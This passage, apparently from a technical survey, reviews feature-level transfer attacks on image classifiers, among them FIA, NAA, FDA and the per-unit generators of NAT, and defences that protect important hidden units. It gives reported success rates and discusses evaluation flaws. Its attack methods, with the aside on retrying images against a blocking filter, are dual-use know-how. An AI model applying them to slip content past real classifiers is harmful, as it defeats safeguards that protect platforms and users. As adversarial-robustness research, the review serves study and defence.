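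The three attributions add up to the score of 4. Zhang and colleagues call this property completeness, and it lets the attacker read each attribution as a share of the score. It holds for the exact method whenever the black image's score is close to zero.

### The shortcut behind NAA

The exact attribution of a unit depends on two numbers at each copy. Let u be the gradient of the score with respect to the unit, and let v be the rate at which the unit's activation rises along the path. The attribution is the average of u · v. For any two lists of numbers,

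average of u · v = (average of u) · (average of v) + covariance of u and v

The covariance measures whether u and v tend to be high at the same copies. Zhang and colleagues assume that it is zero. The average of v is simply the total change in activation from the black image to the picture, written Δaⱼ, so

attributionⱼ ≈ Δaⱼ · (average of ∂s/∂aⱼ over the copies)

They justify the assumption by noting that u depends on the layers after the unit and v on the layers before it. But u also depends on the activations entering the later layers, which the earlier layers produce.

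A small change to the example makes the shortcut fail. Suppose H stays at zero until the picture reaches half its brightness and then rises steadily to 2. Its gradient is 4 until H passes 1, which now happens three quarters of the way along the path, so the average gradient is 3. The shortcut gives an attribution of 2 · 3 = 6, but H still contributes only 4 to the score. The attribution is too high because the average includes the high gradient from the first half of the path, when H was not changing. Completeness also fails, since the attributions add up to 6 instead of 4.

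Zhang and colleagues adopted the shortcut to save computation. They estimate that the exact method needs nearly a million gradient computations per copy, because it computes v with a separate gradient for every unit, while the shortcut needs one. However, the difference between a unit's activations at two neighbouring copies approximates v without those separate gradients, and the forward passes already produce these activations for all units at once.

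They also suggest that the assumption improves transfer because it stops the attribution from fitting the exact interaction between the surrogate's early and late layers. They offer, as partial support, the finding that perturbations transfer well from Inception-V3 to its relative Inception-V4. They did not compare the shortcut with exact attributions.

### Positive and negative units

Zhang and colleagues let the attacker treat units that support the correct class differently from units that count against it. The attack minimises

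Σ f(attributionⱼ) over the positive units − γ · Σ f(−attributionⱼ) over the negative units

A γ above 1 gives more weight to strengthening the negative units. The function f can emphasise large attributions, for example by squaring them, or reduce their influence by taking logarithms. Zhang and colleagues tried five functions for each group. They got the best results with γ = 1 and no transformation, so concentrating on the few most important units did not help. Strengthening the units that count against the correct class mattered as much as weakening those that support it.

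With these settings, the objective becomes a plain weighted sum of activations, because the activations for the black image are constants that don't affect the gradient. NAA then has the same form as FIA and differs only in where the weights come from.

Both attacks compute their weights once, before the first step. Each step then recomputes the activations and the gradient of their weighted sum with respect to the pixels. A ten-step attack needs 40 backward passes, 30 for the weights and 10 for the steps.

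### FIA and NAA against FDA

Zhibo Wang and colleagues compared FIA with FDA and NRDM. NRDM pushes a layer's activations as far as possible from their clean values and treats all units alike. All three attacked the same layer with a budget of 16 and ten steps. The table gives success rates for perturbations made on Inception-V3.

| Attack | Inception-V3 itself | ResNet-152 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
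| Output-based, with momentum | 100.0% | 29.7% | 38.6% |
| NRDM | 90.2% | 31.8% | 38.5% |
| FDA | 81.3% | 25.5% | 31.5% |
| FIA | 98.3% | 64.9% | 71.4% |

FIA fooled ResNet-152 more than twice as often as any of the others. FDA did worse than NRDM, which does not use activity to choose units, but FDA produced better perturbations than NRDM when VGG-16 was the surrogate. Sorting units by activity therefore gave no consistent advantage over treating them all alike, while weighting them by averaged gradients helped with every surrogate.

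This is the most direct published evidence on whether a unit's activity is a good sign of its importance, but FDA and FIA differ in more than their choice of units. FDA's early updates usually serve mostly to raise faint units, whereas FIA minimises a simple sum. A better-controlled test would keep FIA's sum but replace its weights with the clean activations.

VGG-16 was the best surrogate. Perturbations made on it with FIA fooled each of the six other ordinary networks on more than 90% of pictures. Zhibo Wang and colleagues suggest that an attack made on a larger network can more easily get stuck on features peculiar to that network.

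Zhang and colleagues then compared NAA with both earlier attacks. Some of their target models had undergone ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial images made on several other models to the training data. The table again shows success rates for perturbations made on Inception-V3.

| Target | FDA | FIA | NAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V4 | 42.9% | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| ResNet-v2-152 | 35.4% | 71.6% | 77.1% |
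| Inception-V3, ensemble-trained on three models | 8.9% | 36.1% | 50.5% |
| Inception-ResNet-V2, ensemble-trained | 2.3% | 20.0% | 31.5% |

NAA's lead over FIA is modest on ordinary networks and much larger on defended ones, though part of the larger lead may come from FIA's settings. When Zhibo Wang and colleagues tested FIA with the lower masking rate that suits defended networks, it fooled the ensemble-trained Inception-V3 on 43.9% of pictures and the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet-V2 on 23.5%. Against those figures, NAA's lead falls from 14.4 to 6.6 percentage points on the first network and from 11.5 to 8 on the second. The two research groups used different sets of 1,000 pictures, so this comparison is approximate.

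### Why FDA does worse here than in its own paper

In these tests, FDA fooled the surrogate itself, an Inception-V3 to which it had full access, on only 81.3% of pictures. Ganeshan and colleagues had reported 99.8% on the same architecture, with a quarter of the budget and half the steps. The larger budget and extra steps should have made the attack stronger, so they cannot explain the drop.

The likely reason is that the original FDA attack covers the whole network, whereas Zhibo Wang and colleagues applied it to a single block, Mixed_5b, as they did for the other attacks on hidden layers. Zhang and colleagues used the same block. FIA fooled the surrogate on 98.3% of pictures through that block, so a single layer can be enough for an attack with good weights. FDA seems to need the other layers to make up for its cruder choice of units.

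The comparison is a fair test of how to choose units within one layer, but it is weaker evidence about FDA as its inventors designed it. From VGG-16 to Inception-V3, the one-layer version succeeded on 76.1% of pictures, compared with 90.9% for the full version. Conditions in Ganeshan and colleagues' tests were probably easier, though, since the output-based attack with momentum also did better there. From ResNet-152, the one-layer version did slightly better than the full version, with 60.7% against 56.6%. FIA beat both versions, with 95.7% from VGG-16 and 85.3% from ResNet-152.

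### Cases where FDA beats FIA

Even the one-layer version of FDA sometimes beats FIA in Zhang and colleagues' results. With ResNet-v2-152 as the surrogate, FDA fooled Inception-V4 on 84.1% of pictures, and FIA fooled it on 81.6%. Against Inception-V3, FDA led by 83.9% to 83.0% with the same surrogate, and by 84.8% to 84.1% with Inception-V4 as the surrogate. The last two gaps are nine and seven pictures out of 1,000, which could easily be chance. NAA beat FDA in all three cases, by 0.9 to 2.0 points.

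Zhang and colleagues repeated the tests after adding two techniques, one that varies the input and one that spreads the perturbation over neighbouring pixels. FDA kept its small lead when attacks built on Inception-V4 were tested on Inception-V3, with a success rate of 91.4% against FIA's 90.6%. With ResNet-v2-152 as the surrogate, FDA fell far behind on Inception-V4, with 60.1% against 88.4%. Oddly, the added techniques made FDA much weaker on that surrogate, though they helped FIA.

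FDA's strong results also did not carry over to defended targets. When attacks built on ResNet-v2-152 were tested on the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet-V2, FDA succeeded on 11.5% of pictures, FIA on 29.3% and NAA on 46.7%. Choosing units by their activity can therefore work adequately for some pairs of ordinary networks, but it worked poorly on every ensemble-trained target in these tests.

### What happens with a stronger optimiser

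*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tested these attacks on ten surrogates, including four vision transformers, which split an image into patches and exchange information between them. It used a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps, and tuned each attack's settings separately. It also applied each target's usual resizing and cropping, which the evaluations of FIA and NAA had left out or simplified. This preprocessing makes attacks slightly less effective.

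The table gives the target models' accuracy under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. These results are for a basic iterative optimiser without momentum.

| Surrogate | Output-based | FDA | FIA | NAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 87.8% | 85.1% | 68.5% | 70.3% |
| VGG-19 | 91.2% | 93.9% | 71.9% | 78.4% |
| ViT-B, a vision transformer | 90.3% | 96.6% | 76.1% | 65.0% |
| Average over ten surrogates | 91.6% | 94.7% | 80.1% | 72.7% |

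With this optimiser, NAA was the best overall of the attacks that Li and colleagues could run on all ten surrogates, but FIA was better on ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Zhang and colleagues' finding that NAA improves on FIA therefore depends partly on their choice of surrogates. FDA, again used to attack a middle layer, was weaker on average than the plain output-based attack.

Li and colleagues then switched to a stronger optimiser, which uses a form of momentum and, at every step, adds random noise to the picture, drops patches of the perturbation, and resizes and shifts the picture. With this optimiser, the plain output-based attack cut average accuracy to 42.4%, NAA to 42.6%, and FIA only to 54.1%. NAA still helped on some surrogates, such as Inception-V3, where it lowered the targets' accuracy to 54.7%, compared with 58.6% for the plain attack. On ResNet-50, it made the attack slightly weaker.

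Randomly changing the picture at every step probably has much the same effect as FIA's masks, since both average out features specific to the surrogate. Li and colleagues found direct support for this in another attack, TAIG, which averages gradients along a path as NAA does but applies them to the pixels instead of the hidden units. A plain attack with the same random changes and the same number of backward passes did better than TAIG.

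This conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' results, in which NAA kept a large lead after they added random resizing to every attack. With resizing, NAA succeeded on 89.4% of pictures from Inception-V3 to Inception-V4, compared with 70.0% for the output-based attack. The stronger optimiser uses more kinds of random change and ten times as many steps, which may be why the lead disappeared. Weighting the units may still help an attacker who cannot run that many steps.

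### Variants and results up to 2026

Most later variants keep the weighted sum but compute the weights differently. *DANAA* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) replaced NAA's straight path from a black image with a curved path that starts at the original picture and follows the gradient with added random noise. They reported an average gain of 7.1 percentage points over NAA on adversarially trained targets.

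In *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability*, Luo and Ge (2025) argued that existing weights mainly reflect what the picture shows and neglect textures and edges, which image networks also rely on. When computing the weights, they mix blocks of the picture and also parts of its frequency spectrum.

The benchmark by Xiaosen Wang and colleagues shows how the methods compared in February 2026. It uses ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. ViT and PiT are vision transformers.

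| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-V3 | ViT | PiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output-based, with momentum | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 22.5% |
| FIA | 71.2% | 40.2% | 12.6% | 19.9% |
| NAA | 61.6% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 29.6% |
| DANAA | 86.3% | 69.9% | 23.4% | 36.0% |
| RPA | 85.8% | 76.3% | 35.9% | 47.5% |
| BFA | 94.1% | 84.8% | 52.7% | 73.2% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 95.3% |

FIA's weights helped against VGG-16 but not against the two transformers, where FIA did slightly worse than the output-based attack. Knowing which units matter in a ResNet-50 may not help much in predicting what a transformer uses. NAA did better than FIA on the transformers but worse on VGG-16. It fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, on only 84.7% of pictures, well below the 93% to 98% that Zhang and colleagues report for their own surrogates, so the benchmark may not have used the best settings for NAA.

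Better weights close part of the gap. RPA uses FIA's method but masks patches of various sizes instead of single pixels, and this change alone nearly tripled the success rate on ViT. BFA computes its weights from images taken partway through an ordinary attack and treats positive and negative units differently. It had the highest average success rate among the benchmarked attacks that change the objective.

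OPS averages gradients over many random transformations and small perturbations of the picture, without weighting hidden units, and it beat BFA on ViT by 38 percentage points. The benchmark fixes the number of steps but not the number of gradients an attack may compute at each step, so some of that lead may come from extra computation. Even so, FIA and NAA are now mainly baselines for newer attacks, and an attacker who wants to fool an unseen transformer has better options.

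## Neuron Attack for Transferability (2025): training one generator per unit

An attack aimed at a whole layer can miss most of its units. Nakka and Alahi (2025) examined an attack meant to disturb all 512 units in one layer of VGG-16, counting each channel as one unit. It strongly changed one unit and moderately changed a handful, but left about 424 largely unaffected. To see what the eight most changed units respond to, they synthesised an image that excites each one. All eight images contained similar circular textures, and the attack added much the same circles to every picture. Their method, Neuron Attack for Transferability (NAT), therefore trains a separate attack for each unit.

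### Training a network to produce the perturbations

The attack they examined, LTP, comes from *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* by Nakka and Salzmann (2021). While FIA and NAA optimise the pixels of each picture separately, LTP trains a second network, called a generator, that takes in a picture and outputs an altered one.

1. Give the generator a training picture x and bring its output within the budget, which produces x′.
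2. Run x and x′ through the surrogate, whose weights stay fixed, and record the activations in one middle layer.
3. Compute the squared distance between the two sets of activations, ‖a(x′) − a(x)‖².
4. Backpropagate through the surrogate into the generator, and adjust the generator's weights to increase this distance.

After training on ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures, the generator needs one forward pass to attack a new picture, and the attacker no longer needs the surrogate.

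Earlier generators targeted the output. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) trained its generator with a loss computed from the class scores, and *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) used a loss that compares the scores of the clean and altered pictures. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022), or BIA, targets a middle layer like LTP, but lowers the cosine similarity between the clean and altered activations.

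A generator's perturbations can transfer much better than those from a per-picture attack with the same objective. Nakka and Salzmann used LTP's squared distance in ten steps of PGD, with a budget of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale. The PGD perturbations made on VGG-16 fooled four other networks on 41.7% of pictures on average, compared with 71.6% for those from a generator trained against VGG-16. The generator's perturbations probably depend less on the surrogate because it has to find patterns that work on many pictures, while PGD can exploit details of a single one. But plain PGD is a weak baseline for transfer, as it was in FDA's tests.

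### Why a layer-wide attack settles on a few units

Squaring the distance favors a large change in one unit over small changes in many. A perturbation that shifts one unit by 10 adds 100 to the objective, while one that shifts ten units by 1 each adds 10. The gradient also pushes each activation in proportion to how far it has already moved, so a unit that moves more than the others early on tends to keep doing so.

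This cannot be the whole explanation, because BIA also produces circles and doesn't use squared distance. But cosine similarity may have a similar effect, since one very large activation can change the direction of the whole list. Nakka and Alahi also suggest that a single perturbation may not be able to disturb many units at once because the units respond to conflicting patterns. Nakka and Salzmann had already noticed in 2021 that LTP affects only a few channels, but NAT turned this into a reason to attack units one at a time.

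### One generator for each unit

Nakka and Alahi kept LTP's surrogate, VGG-16, and its layer 18, a convolutional layer in the middle of the network followed by a ReLU. They changed only the objective. The generator for unit j maximises

Lⱼ = ‖aⱼ(x′) − aⱼ(x)‖²

where aⱼ is the grid of activations in channel j. The other 511 channels do not enter the objective, so they can move in any direction.

Fully training all 512 generators would take too long, so Nakka and Alahi first trained each one for 15 minutes on about 3% of ImageNet's training pictures. They tested all 512 on a different network, DenseNet-121, and fully trained the 40 that fooled it most often. The short training runs add up to 128 hours of computing. If training time grows in proportion to the number of pictures, full training takes about 8 hours per generator, or 320 hours for the 40.

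The objective rewards any change in activation, but a ReLU unit's activation can rise much further than it can fall. Silencing a unit with an activation of 2 adds 4 to the objective, while raising it to 10 adds 64. The generators therefore probably learn mostly to excite their units rather than suppress them. The patterns they add support this, because they resemble images synthesised to excite the same units. A generator can learn from other pictures what excites a unit and then add that texture everywhere, so it may also be able to switch on silent units, which FDA cannot do directly.

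NAT also chooses units differently from the earlier attacks. It ranks each unit by how often a perturbation trained on it fools another network, not by the unit's activity or attribution. A unit's rank is therefore a poor measure of how much VGG-16 itself relies on that unit for a given picture.

The repeated optimisation now takes place during training. Once the generator is trained, the attacker can alter any number of new pictures with one pass each. However, the generator cannot adjust its changes according to how an individual picture's activations respond, as a per-picture attack does at every step.

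### Results on 41 networks

Nakka and Alahi tested the attack on 5,000 ImageNet pictures with a budget of 10. The 41 target networks were 16 convolutional networks, 7 transformers, and 18 hybrids of the two or other efficient designs. They compared the attack with four earlier generators, also trained against VGG-16. The table gives average fooling rates. When an attack gets several tries, it counts as a success if any of them changes the label.

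| Targets | Best earlier attack | NAT, one try | NAT, ten tries | NAT, forty tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 71.5% (LTP) | 84.0% | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| Transformers | 18.9% (BIA) | 25.0% | 44.9% | 53.5% |
| Hybrid and other | 35.4% (LTP) | 53.6% | 74.1% | 79.1% |

With one try, NAT beat all four earlier attacks on 38 of the 41 networks. The exceptions were AlexNet and two versions of the basic vision transformer, ViT. The targets included DenseNet-121, which had also been used to choose the units, but leaving it out lowers the averages for convolutional networks by less than a point for both NAT and LTP.

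The results for individual units help explain why NAT does better. The generator for unit 241 produces circles like those of LTP and BIA. Its average fooling rate over all 41 networks was 43.4%, close to LTP's 44.6%, so attacking this one unit was about as effective as attacking the whole layer, as LTP does. The generator for unit 391 used the same surrogate, layer and budget but averaged 64.4%, so changing only the unit raised the rate by 21 percentage points.

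By these averages, 35 of the 40 generators beat LTP (the paper reports 37). But Nakka and Alahi had picked the 40 because they transferred well, and did not fully train a random selection for comparison, so this result does not show that attacking one unit usually beats attacking the layer.

The choice of surrogate can matter more than the choice of unit. In Nakka and Salzmann's original tests, which used the same budget and number of pictures as NAT's, LTP trained against DenseNet-121 fooled ResNet-152 on 98.7% of pictures. NAT trained against VGG-16 fooled it on 89.1% with one try and 97.1% with ten. NAT's experiments used only VGG-16 as a surrogate, so nobody knows how much the method would help with a better one.

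NAT also worked on networks trained to recognise bird species, car models and aircraft, even though its generators were trained only on ImageNet pictures. One try cut the average accuracy of nine such networks from 90.8% to 40.9%, compared with 44.1% for the best earlier generator, and ten tries cut it to 18.0%. On the ResNet-50 networks, however, an earlier generator reduced accuracy more than a single try of NAT did on all three kinds of picture.

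More recent work has gone back to layer-wide objectives. *Improving Black-Box Generative Attacks via Generator Semantic Consistency* (Jeong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) kept the objectives of existing attacks but changed how the generator trains, so that its early layers preserve the outlines of objects. This raised LTP's average fooling rate on unseen networks by 7.7 percentage points. LTP also had the highest average success rate of seven generator-based attacks in the 2026 benchmark by Xiaosen Wang and colleagues, which does not include NAT.

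### What changes when the attacker has several tries

Xiaosen Wang and colleagues define transfer attacks as those that need no interaction with the target. NAT's one-try results fit that definition, but an attacker who gets ten tries has a different kind of access. To stop after the first success, the attacker must see how the target responds. Someone uploading a banned image to a website can see whether the filter blocks it and try again, but someone walking past a camera may get only one chance. The attacker doesn't need feedback if they can submit all ten versions and need only one to get through, but the target still has to accept repeated submissions.

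*SoK* (Suya, 2023) separates attackers' access by whether they can make interactive queries, how detailed the feedback is, and what other data they hold. Attacks are comparable only when they have the same access, and Suya overturned one published claim by strengthening a weak baseline that was allowed queries. In NAT's tests, each earlier attack had one generator and therefore one try. A fair comparison at ten tries would also give LTP ten generators, perhaps trained against different layers or surrogates.

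Nakka and Alahi describe their generators as complementary. Trying more generators does help, but they often fail on the same pictures. Individual generators fool a transformer on roughly 20% of pictures. If ten generators succeeded independently at that rate, at least one would succeed on 89% of pictures, about twice the measured 44.9%.

Extra tries also make the fooling rate easier to raise, because it counts every change of label. Jeong and colleagues point out that this includes changes from one wrong label to another and accidental corrections. In one of their tests, on defended networks, an attack corrected 9.5% of the pictures the networks had originally mislabelled. Such changes matter most for less accurate targets such as AlexNet, which mislabelled 43% of NAT's test pictures before any attack.

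### Choosing units without another network

An attacker may not have a second network to rank the generators on. Nakka and Alahi repeated the selection using VGG-16 itself, where nearly all the briefly trained generators had high fooling rates, which made them hard to rank. With forty tries, the set chosen this way still fooled convolutional networks on 95.6% of pictures, transformers on 51.4% and the remaining group on 78.3%. All three figures are within about two percentage points of those for the set chosen with DenseNet-121.

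The first-ranked unit is a stricter test of a ranking than forty tries, since even a poor ranking can succeed in forty tries if one generator in the list is good. Unit 329 came first in VGG-16's ranking, and its generator averaged 56.4% over the 41 networks. This was well above LTP's 44.6% but below the 60.6% for unit 250, which came first in DenseNet-121's ranking. The best unit, 391, was first in neither ranking and sixth in DenseNet-121's.

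The attacker in this test still benefits indirectly from other networks. Nakka and Alahi took layer 18 from LTP, where Nakka and Salzmann had chosen it after testing how well attacks on different layers transferred.

### Do different networks share the same units?

The published rankings for DenseNet-121 and ResNet-152 share 32 of their top 40 units, including the first two, while two random choices of 40 from 512 would share only about three. The rankings for VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 share 20. This is some evidence that certain units in VGG-16 respond to patterns that disrupt convolutional networks in general.

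Nakka and Alahi go further and conclude that the networks contain similar units. They did not record activations in the target networks, so a perturbation might fool a target without affecting any unit similar to the one it was trained on. For example, a strong repeated texture could mislead many networks by covering up the object.

Comparing the networks' activations gives more direct evidence. Nakka and Salzmann measured the similarity of whole layers on a scale where 1 means two layers represent a set of pictures in essentially the same way. Layer 18 of VGG-16 scored 0.75 with a middle layer of DenseNet-121, but only 0.31 with an early one. They also found that the units LTP disturbed most in ResNet-152 and VGG-16 respond to similar textures.

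*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) looked for matching units without attacking the models. It found units that respond to the same object parts, outlines or colours in eight vision models, including convolutional networks, transformers and image generators. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) shows similar matches between two kinds of vision transformer at three sizes.

Some units therefore have counterparts even in very different designs, but NAT's perturbations transfer poorly from VGG-16 to transformers. The units it attacks may lack counterparts in transformers, or transformers may rely less on those counterparts. The best unit to attack also depends on the target network. Unit 391 was best for 23 of the 41 networks, but unit 174, which ranked 32nd on DenseNet-121, was best against both versions of ViT.

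## Defences that protect important units, and how they fare

Defenders can also use knowledge of which units matter. An attack that targets only a network's output still changes some hidden units much more than others, and several defences try to block or reverse those changes.

### What successful attacks do to important units

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) uses network dissection, which compares each unit's activity with human labels for things such as objects and textures in the same pictures. When an attack pushed pictures towards a chosen wrong class, peak activations fell in units related to the original class, rose in units related to the wrong class, and changed less in unrelated units.

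In *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, Kulkarni and Weng (2024) attacked five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with 50 steps of PGD and measured how the average activations of each class's most important units changed. They used averages because a few unusual images can distort peak activations. The table shows results averaged over the five networks.

| Units important to | Change when the attack succeeded | Change when it failed |
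|---|---|---|
| The true class | −33.3% | −48.3% |
| The new class | +32.6% | no new class |
| Other classes | +0.2% | −4.5% |
| No class | −0.2% | −11.7% |

On average, failed attacks lowered the true class's units more than successful ones did, though the reverse was true in two of the five networks. Lowering these units is therefore not enough to change the label. The clearest difference is the rise in the new class's units, which occurred in all five networks. The comparison is rough, because the pictures that resisted the attack probably had a larger lead to begin with.

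Some of this pattern is inevitable, because an attack can change the label only by changing units in the last hidden layer that favour one class over the other. The measurements confirm that attacks reach these units, but they don't show that the most active units are the important ones.

The pattern seems weaker in early layers. *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (2019) suggests the changes there can be too subtle for network dissection to detect. *Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (2022) identified the first-layer channels whose removal hurt a ResNet-50 most. Strong FGSM perturbations tended to change these channels more than the others, but the difference shrank with longer training.

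### A mask for each class

Kulkarni and Weng's defence tries to stop activity from shifting to another class's units. It leaves the network's weights alone and works on the last hidden layer, where it treats each channel as one unit:

1. Before deployment, rank the units by their importance to each class and keep the top k for that class. On CIFAR-10, k is 50 out of 512 or 640 units, depending on the network.
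2. When a picture arrives, add a little random noise to it and run it through the network to get a provisional label.
3. Run the picture through again without the noise, set every unit outside the provisional label's top k to almost zero, and use the resulting scores.

They tried two ways of ranking the units. One, leave-one-out ranking, silences one unit at a time and measures how far a class's score falls, averaged over pictures of that class. If the layer feeds the class scores directly, this fall is the unit's average activation times its weight to the class. The ranking therefore reflects both how active a unit is and how much it affects the class's score, much like the suppression bound derived earlier, but it ignores the unit's weight to the rival class.

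The other ranking uses CLIP, a separate model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. A unit ranks high for "cat" if it tends to be active on the pictures that CLIP matches to the word. Ranking 512 units this way takes 2 minutes, compared with 28 for leave-one-out ranking, but it doesn't measure how the network uses each unit.

In the earlier example with units D, E and F, suppose an attacker raises F from 0.8 to 2.0. The cat score falls to 4.0 and the dog score rises to 4.4, so the label becomes "dog". If the provisional label is still "cat" and the mask keeps D and E, the scores become 6.0 for cat and 2.4 for dog, which restores the right answer. But if the provisional label is "dog" and the mask keeps D and F, the scores become 1.0 for cat and 3.8 for dog, which increases the wrong answer's lead from 0.4 to 2.8.

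The defence therefore depends on getting the provisional label right, which is why it adds noise. An attack often pushes a picture only just past the boundary between two classes, so a small random change can move it back across.

### Results against attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows how the defence works can compute a perturbation on the undefended network that makes the provisional label wrong, then apply it to the defended network. Kulkarni and Weng used nine attacks, six of which were transfer attacks of this kind and three of which ran directly on the defended network. They counted a picture as correctly classified only if the network labelled it correctly under all nine. The table gives accuracy with leave-one-out ranking for four of the eleven networks they tested. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet.

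| Pictures and network | AutoAttack, undefended | AutoAttack, defended | Nine attacks, undefended | Nine attacks, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.1% | 54.9% | 51.0% | 52.3% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 56.2% | 59.6% | 56.1% | 57.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 27.2% | 32.1% | 27.1% | 30.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 34.6% | 37.4% | 34.6% | 35.5% |

Across all the networks and both rankings, the defence raised accuracy against the nine attacks by 0.6 to 3.0 percentage points. The reported gain of 1.8 points on the WideResNet is too high. One of the transfer attacks alone left only 57.3% of pictures correctly classified, so accuracy against all nine cannot be the reported 57.9%, and the gain is at most 1.2 points.

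Protecting important units about doubles the time needed to classify a picture. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures fell by at most 0.6 points. On ImageNet, it fell by up to 1.6 points with the CLIP ranking and did not fall with leave-one-out ranking.

Tests on the WideResNet separate the effects of the mask and the noise. Without the noise, masks based on either ranking scored exactly the same as the undefended network against the nine attacks, as the example suggests. Noise barely helped on its own or with a mask that kept 50 randomly chosen units for each class, so the choice of units matters. The published tests of FDA lack this kind of control. The random masks also barely affected accuracy on clean pictures, which suggests that the last hidden layer is highly redundant.

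Even the small gain may be an overestimate. On the WideResNet with the CLIP ranking, AutoAttack run directly on the defended network left 60.3% of pictures correctly classified, while a transfer attack left 57.5%. Carlini and colleagues treat a transfer attack that outperforms a direct one as a warning sign of masked gradients. The cause may be that the defence divides the provisional scores by 0.01 before converting them to probabilities. This turns a lead of 1 into a lead of 100, so almost no gradient passes through. None of the nine attacks, as described, softens these probabilities when computing its gradient.

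Kulkarni and Weng checked for gradient masking in several ways. One ResNet-18 classified 61.8% of pictures correctly under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and 54.8% under AutoAttack. They also found that the loss changed smoothly around the picture. These checks make severe masking unlikely, but they don't rule out a modest effect, and the defence's gain is also modest.

### Changing the picture instead of the units

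Chen, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Fight Perturbations with Perturbations*, tried to reverse the attack by changing the pixels. They defined a unit's influence as its activation times the gradient of the predicted class's confidence with respect to that activation. They compared clean and attacked pictures and found that attacks usually reduced the influence of the most influential units and increased that of the least influential.

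For each picture in a set of clean pictures, the defence picks the five most and five least influential units, then computes and stores a pixel change intended to strengthen the first group and weaken the second. For a new picture, it chooses a stored change by comparing the picture's other units with a template, then scales the change and adds it to the picture. The printed formulas have the wrong sign because they add the gradient of the second group's total minus the first group's, which would help the attacker.

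On an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10, the defence corrected an average of about 98% of attacked pictures across 13 attacks. Weakening the least influential units seemed to matter slightly more than strengthening the most influential ones. On another network, the defence corrected over 90% of attacked pictures when it only weakened units and 88% when it only strengthened them. This fits Kulkarni and Weng's finding that the rise in the new class's units distinguishes successful attacks.

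Chen and colleagues also designed two attacks against the defence. One kept each unit's influence close to its clean value, and the other changed the units that the defence uses to choose a stored correction. The attacks succeeded on 14% to 31% of pictures. But each ran for only ten rounds, and neither included the correction in its gradient calculation. An attacker who knows the defence could account for the correction when optimising the picture, so these results are weak evidence of the defence's strength.

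### Keeping only the most active units

In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) proposed a defence that selects units purely by activity. It replaces every ReLU with k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), a function that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the others to zero. They usually kept 10% or 20% of the values.

This defence aims to disrupt the attacker's gradients, not to protect units that support the right answer. Suppose a layer has two units, P and Q, and sets the smaller one to zero. The score is P − Q. If P is 2.01 and Q is 2.00, the score is 2.01. If a tiny change to the picture swaps the two values, the score drops to −2.01. With ReLU units, which would keep both values, the score would only move from 0.01 to −0.01.

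Just before the swap, the gradient depends only on P, so the attacker can't tell from it that Q is about to replace P. In a deep network, a swap in one layer can cause others in later layers. Xiao and colleagues proved that, in a layer with random weights, the distance to the next swap tends to shrink as the layer gets wider. Training still works because different pictures use largely different sets of units. A small change in the weights triggers swaps for only a few of the many pictures averaged in the training loss.

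The example also shows the weakness of the idea, because a jump that hides the way to a wrong answer can also put a wrong answer very close to the original picture. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether an attacker could find these nearby wrong answers. An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence by someone who knows how that defence works.

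They began with PGD, using 400 steps instead of the 20 to 40 in the original tests. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. When they plotted the correct class's lead along a random direction, it stayed roughly level and then jumped, even though the largest input change in the plot was 0.1% of the pixel range. The gradient therefore gave information only about the level stretch where it was computed.

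So they estimated the average slope over a wider area. At each step, they sampled 20,000 random changes to the picture, about as large as the budget of 8/255, and combined the results into one direction. Averaging smooths out the jumps but takes about two million samples per picture over 100 steps. The table compares the resulting accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the figures Xiao and colleagues reported for a ResNet-18.

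| Training | ReLU, original tests | k-WTA, original tests | k-WTA, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 13.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 43.6% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

k-WTA did more harm than good. With ReLU units, adversarial training had kept 43.6% of pictures correct against the original set of attacks, and k-WTA removed nearly all of that protection. Tramèr and colleagues point out that adversarial training needs an attack that reliably finds adversarial examples. PGD can't do this on a k-WTA network, so the network trains on weak examples and does not learn to resist stronger ones.

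Xiao and colleagues tested for masked gradients by transferring attacks from other networks. These attacks did less damage than ones using the network's own gradients, which the researchers took as a sign that the gradients were not masked. But transfer attacks are often weak even against undefended networks, so this result is little evidence against masking. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) similarly criticises the original tests for leaving out attackers who could query the network and had its training data.

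The result concerns only the jumps, so very large activations might protect a network in some other way. It shows that silencing all but the most active units does not by itself protect a network.

### Using hidden layers to test a defence

In *LAFEAT*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2021) used hidden layers to attack defended networks. They suspected that some defences had trained networks to resist attacks on the output while leaving earlier layers exposed.

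LAFEAT first trains a small classifier on each hidden block of the network, without changing the network. Each classifier averages each channel over the image and predicts the label from these averages, so its weights show which channels favour which class. The weights also separate units that support the correct class from units that count against it, which a ranking by activity does not do.

The attack then combines the scores from one of these classifiers with the network's own:

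z = β · s / m + (1 − β) · s′ / m′

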